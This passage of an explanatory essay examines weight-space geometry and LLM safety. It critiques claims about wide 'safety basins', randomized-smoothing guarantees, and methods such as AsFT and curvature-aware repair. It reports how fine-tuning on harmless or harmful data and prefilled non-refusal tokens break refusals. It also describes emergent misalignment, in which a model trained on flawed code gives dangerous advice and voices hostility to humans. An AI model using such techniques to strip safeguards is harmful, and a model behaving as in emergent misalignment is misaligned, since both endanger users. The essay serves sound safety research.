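| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek's distilled model | 359 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

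Chen and colleagues conclude that all common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but the DeepSeek model lies outside the radius they give. That radius is also generous, because it allows the average safety score to fall to 0.9. Along the one random direction for which they report scores, safety was unchanged only up to a noise scale of 0.001, which is a distance of 84.

Fine-tuning on AdvBench's harmful data moved the model only 0.071, but Chen and colleagues give no refusal rate at that distance. The model may have stopped refusing or hardly changed, so the run doesn't show whether distance predicts safety. Their plot does show safety collapsing along an AdvBench direction, but they had stretched that direction to the length of random noise. If they spaced the plot's points as they did for random directions, the first was about 42 from the original model, nearly 600 times as far as fine-tuning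 moved it.

The base model is a better counterexample. It lies at a distance of 26 from the chat model, about a tenth of the basin's radius. Yet Chen and colleagues excluded base models from their tests because, they say, such models can't hold a conversation or be scored on any benchmark. By their account, a move well within the radius can undo everything the chat model learned after pre-training, so staying close to the original weights is not enough to preserve the model's abilities.

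### A guarantee for very short distances

Chen and colleagues also offer a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. It comes from randomized smoothing, a method that replaces a model's score with its average score under random noise. Let p(θ) be the average safety score when Gaussian noise of scale σ is added to the weights θ. If fine-tuning moves the weights to θ′, then

p(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ)

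Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a noise scale of 0.003 and a starting score of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. A move of 0.001 subtracts 0.33, which leaves 0.95, so the guaranteed score is Φ(0.95), or 0.83. The guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.004 and to 0.02 at 0.01, the distance Chen and colleagues list as the edge of the guaranteed region. At 0.071, the distance of the AdvBench run, it is effectively zero.

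The guarantee holds only up to a distance from the model about 65,000 times smaller than the basin's radius. The noise has a total length of 251, but its spread along any single direction is only 0.003. Moving the weights by 0.01 therefore shifts the cloud of noisy models by more than three times its spread in that direction. If the score were 1 on one side of a flat boundary in weight space and 0 on the other, moving straight towards the boundary would lower the average score exactly as fast as the formula allows, so no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the model.

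The guarantee would extend only in proportion to the basin's width. Guaranteeing a score of 0.5 after the longer Alpaca run would require the model to keep its average score of 0.9 under noise of scale 2.45. If typical weights are around 0.02, that is more than a hundred times their size, and no model could still work with that much noise.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over noisy copies, so someone relying on it would have to add fresh noise to the weights before each use. The fine-tuned model itself could be less safe than its noisy copies, as Vicuna was without a system prompt.

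### Fine-tuning compared with noise

Chen and colleagues accept that the guarantee is loose, but argue that ordinary fine-tuning can safely go much farther than it covers because it doesn't follow worst-case directions. They also propose that benign fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model and noise isn't. But fine-tuning improves a model only at the task it trains on, and nothing in that objective protects refusals.

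Their own experiments count against the upper limit. They pre-trained versions of GPT-2 with 127 million weights by several methods, and measured the loss on web text under random noise and after fine-tuning. The methods included the training with noisy weights described earlier, SAM, and continuous dropout, which multiplies the network's internal signals by random factors. These are the losses at the largest distances tested:

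| Pre-training method | Random noise | Tuned on C4 web text | Tuned on mathematics | Tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (AdamW) | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, strong setting | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Continuous dropout, weak setting | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Continuous dropout, strong setting | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| Noise on the weights | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

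In every row, fine-tuning raised the loss more than random noise did. According to the table's labels, fine-tuning moved the weights only a hundredth as far, about 4 compared with 394. Even if that factor of 100 is a misprint, the damage from random noise was not an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning.

Weak continuous dropout made the model much more tolerant of noise than standard training did, but much worse after fine-tuning. This contradicts the "strict correspondence" that Chen and colleagues describe between tolerating noise and resisting forgetting.

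Adding noise to the weights during pre-training did reduce forgetting. In a longer experiment, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss on web text from 2.94 to 3.49 after standard pre-training, and from 2.97 to 3.37 after pre-training with noise, so the increase was about a quarter smaller. The noise-trained model also learned the new task about as fast. This suggests that the region of weight space around a model affects how much it forgets. But these small models had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would preserve a model's refusals.

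### How harmless data can break refusals

The reply that fine-tuning avoids bad directions is plausible at the first step. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) begin by treating a fine-tuning update as a random direction. The expected damage then depends on the average curvature, as it does for a random slice, and is almost zero for a model with billions of weights. They measure this curvature with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian.

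They then argue that an update that starts perpendicular to the damaging directions may not stay perpendicular. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights along x at a constant speed of 1, and that at the start nothing pushes them along y, a direction to which safety is sensitive. If the slope of the fine-tuning loss along y grows in proportion to x, the weights start to move along y at speed c·x. After time t, they have moved t along x and ct²/2 along y. If the safety loss is ½λy², it has risen by λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

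Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the early part of training. It explains how a model could seem safe for a while and then fail quickly. But the theorem assumes the two directions are linked, as they are here when c isn't zero, so it can't show by itself that a particular dataset will do harm.

Experiments show that fine-tuning on harmless data often breaks refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models from several families on 100 harmless examples, and attack success rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The choice of examples made little difference, since random subsets did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most or least with safety.

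Flatness did not show how vulnerable the model was to fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals, estimating the matrix by averaging products of gradients over 100 harmful requests. Safety training had lowered this sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers, so the aligned model was much flatter than the original, yet fine-tuning on 100 examples could break its alignment. After fine-tuning, the sharpness of one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions, on which accuracy fell by about 10%.

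They conclude that fine-tuning breaks safety by sharpening this last part of the network again. But changes in the model's confidence could explain some of the sharpening. If the model chooses between refusing and complying, and refuses with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to its preference for refusing is 1 − p. Raising p from 90% to 99% makes the square of that gradient 100 times smaller. Safety training could therefore make a model look flatter by making it more confident, and the later sharpening could be a result of lost confidence rather than its cause. Confidence alone wouldn't explain why the sharpening was concentrated in the last layers, though.

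Tests of the model's internal signals support the idea that the ability to refuse survives fine-tuning. In a fine-tuned model, a signal favouring refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal favouring compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-like phrase cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights.

### A plot offered to explain emergent misalignment

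Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training a model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave dangerous advice and expressed hostility to humans when asked about unrelated subjects. A control model trained on the same requests with secure code did not.

Chen and colleagues computed the gradient of Qwen2.5-7B on each of the two datasets and plotted the model's scores along both gradient directions. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure-code direction, while the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide along both. They present this as a clear geometric explanation of how a model can become misaligned while staying capable.

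The secure-code control makes this comparison useful because it separates the effect of the flaws from the effect of training on code. But the plot measures only refusals of AdvBench requests. A model could refuse all of those and still give dangerous advice when asked an innocent question, which is the behaviour that needs explaining.

The directions are also gradients at the original weights, and training may not continue in a straight line. If insecure-code training moves the weights only about as far as the Alpaca runs did, the model could still be well inside even the narrower basin. At most, the plot shows that moving along the insecure-code direction harms refusals sooner than moving along the secure-code direction does. It doesn't explain why learning to write flawed code should push a model towards complying with requests about other subjects.

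### A basin both wide and narrow

*AsFT* calls the safe region a "narrow safety basin", which seems to contradict the wide basins that Peng and colleagues found. The difference comes from the directions. *AsFT* takes the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned base as the alignment direction, and gets a harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful examples. It then measures how far a model can move along each before it becomes unsafe:

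| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.0046 |

The models tolerated between 13 and 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction. The basin can still be wide in random directions, because a random step hardly moves a model along any particular harmful direction.

*AsFT* exaggerates when it calls every direction perpendicular to the alignment direction dangerous. Nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to it, and plots by Peng and colleagues show that models tolerate large random steps. *AsFT* also reports that harmful directions are closer to perpendicular (average cosine 0.0006) than random ones (0.0085). The corresponding angles are 89.96 and 89.51 degrees, a tiny difference that doesn't identify what makes a direction harmful.

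The method adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for any movement perpendicular to the alignment direction:

L = L_task + λ‖ΔW⊥‖²

Here ΔW⊥ is the perpendicular part of the change in the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to classify news articles, using data with between 0% and 20% harmful examples. On average, the share of harmful answers fell from 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.1% with the penalty, and accuracy on the task was slightly higher. Llama-3-8B also improved, but when 10% of the data was harmful, it still gave harmful answers 15.2% of the time, down from 73.6%.

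The results are good, but the alignment direction may not be the reason for them. If an update has a cosine of 0.0006 with that direction, more than 99.9999% of its squared length is perpendicular to it, so penalizing the perpendicular part is almost the same as penalizing all movement. Applying the formula to each weight matrix separately could leave more of the update unpenalized. The paper's control penalized movement along the alignment direction instead and didn't reduce harmful answers, as one would expect if the penalty applied to almost none of the update.

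A better control would penalize movement in every direction equally. The closest comparison in the paper is with Lisa, an earlier method that also limits how far the weights drift. The better version of Lisa averaged 14.5% harmful answers in the same tests. This suggests that *AsFT* does more than limit distance, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

*AsFT* also tests a version for cases where the base model isn't available. This version uses harmful data to find harmful directions, then steers fine-tuning away from them. Across five sizes of training set, an average of 9.0% of answers were harmful, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% for the main method. Blocking these directions therefore helps, but fine-tuning can still make the model harmful in other ways.

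### Repairing a model with curvature

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* chooses a direction to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Its premise is that fine-tuning leaves the loss surface for harmful text almost unchanged. The researchers plotted the loss of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning, on a 20-by-20 grid whose axes came from gradients on harmful and harmless text. The pattern of curvature differed between the before and after plots by 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text.

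That measure is 1 minus the absolute value of a correlation, so it ignores the height of the surface and the size of its curvature. A bowl and the same bowl upside down would have a difference of zero. Refusals changed a great deal in similar models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%. A slice of the loss can therefore keep nearly the same shape while the model's behaviour becomes much less safe.

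The repair itself doesn't depend on that claim being exactly right. It changes the weights by

Δθ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H is the Hessian of the loss on text the model should still handle well. The step makes harmful text less likely and moves mostly in directions where the useful loss is flat. Suppose that g is (1, 1) and the useful loss has curvatures of 100 and 1. The step is then (0.01, 1), which raises the harmful loss by about 1.01 and the useful loss by about 0.5. A step straight along g with the same effect on the harmful loss would raise the useful loss by about 13.

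Computing H for a whole language model is impractical, so the researchers adjusted only low-rank adapters and approximated H⁻¹ from a series of gradients. The repair reduced harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to zero in Llama-2-7B, with little loss of performance on other tasks. So some nearby weights restore most refusals, and curvature helps to find them.

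The restored refusals are still easy to bypass. Attacks that began Llama-3.1-8B's answer with four non-refusal tokens succeeded 63.0% of the time after the repair, compared with 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4% for the original model.

They also calculated VISAGE for four fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Harmful responses | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters | 24.7% | 21.1 |
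| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware repair | 1.5% | 56.1 |

Vaccine and SaLoRA are earlier methods for protecting refusals. Their VISAGE scores are close, although Vaccine gave harmful responses more than five times as often as SaLoRA, so the score measures something besides safety at the centre. The paper takes the repaired model's high score as a sign that it would also withstand further adaptation, but it tested this only by adding random noise to the weights. Fine-tuning all four versions again on the same data would show whether the score predicts the effect of fine-tuning. This would be a fairer test than comparing LLaMA2 with Vicuna, because the four versions share an architecture and their scores are much farther apart.
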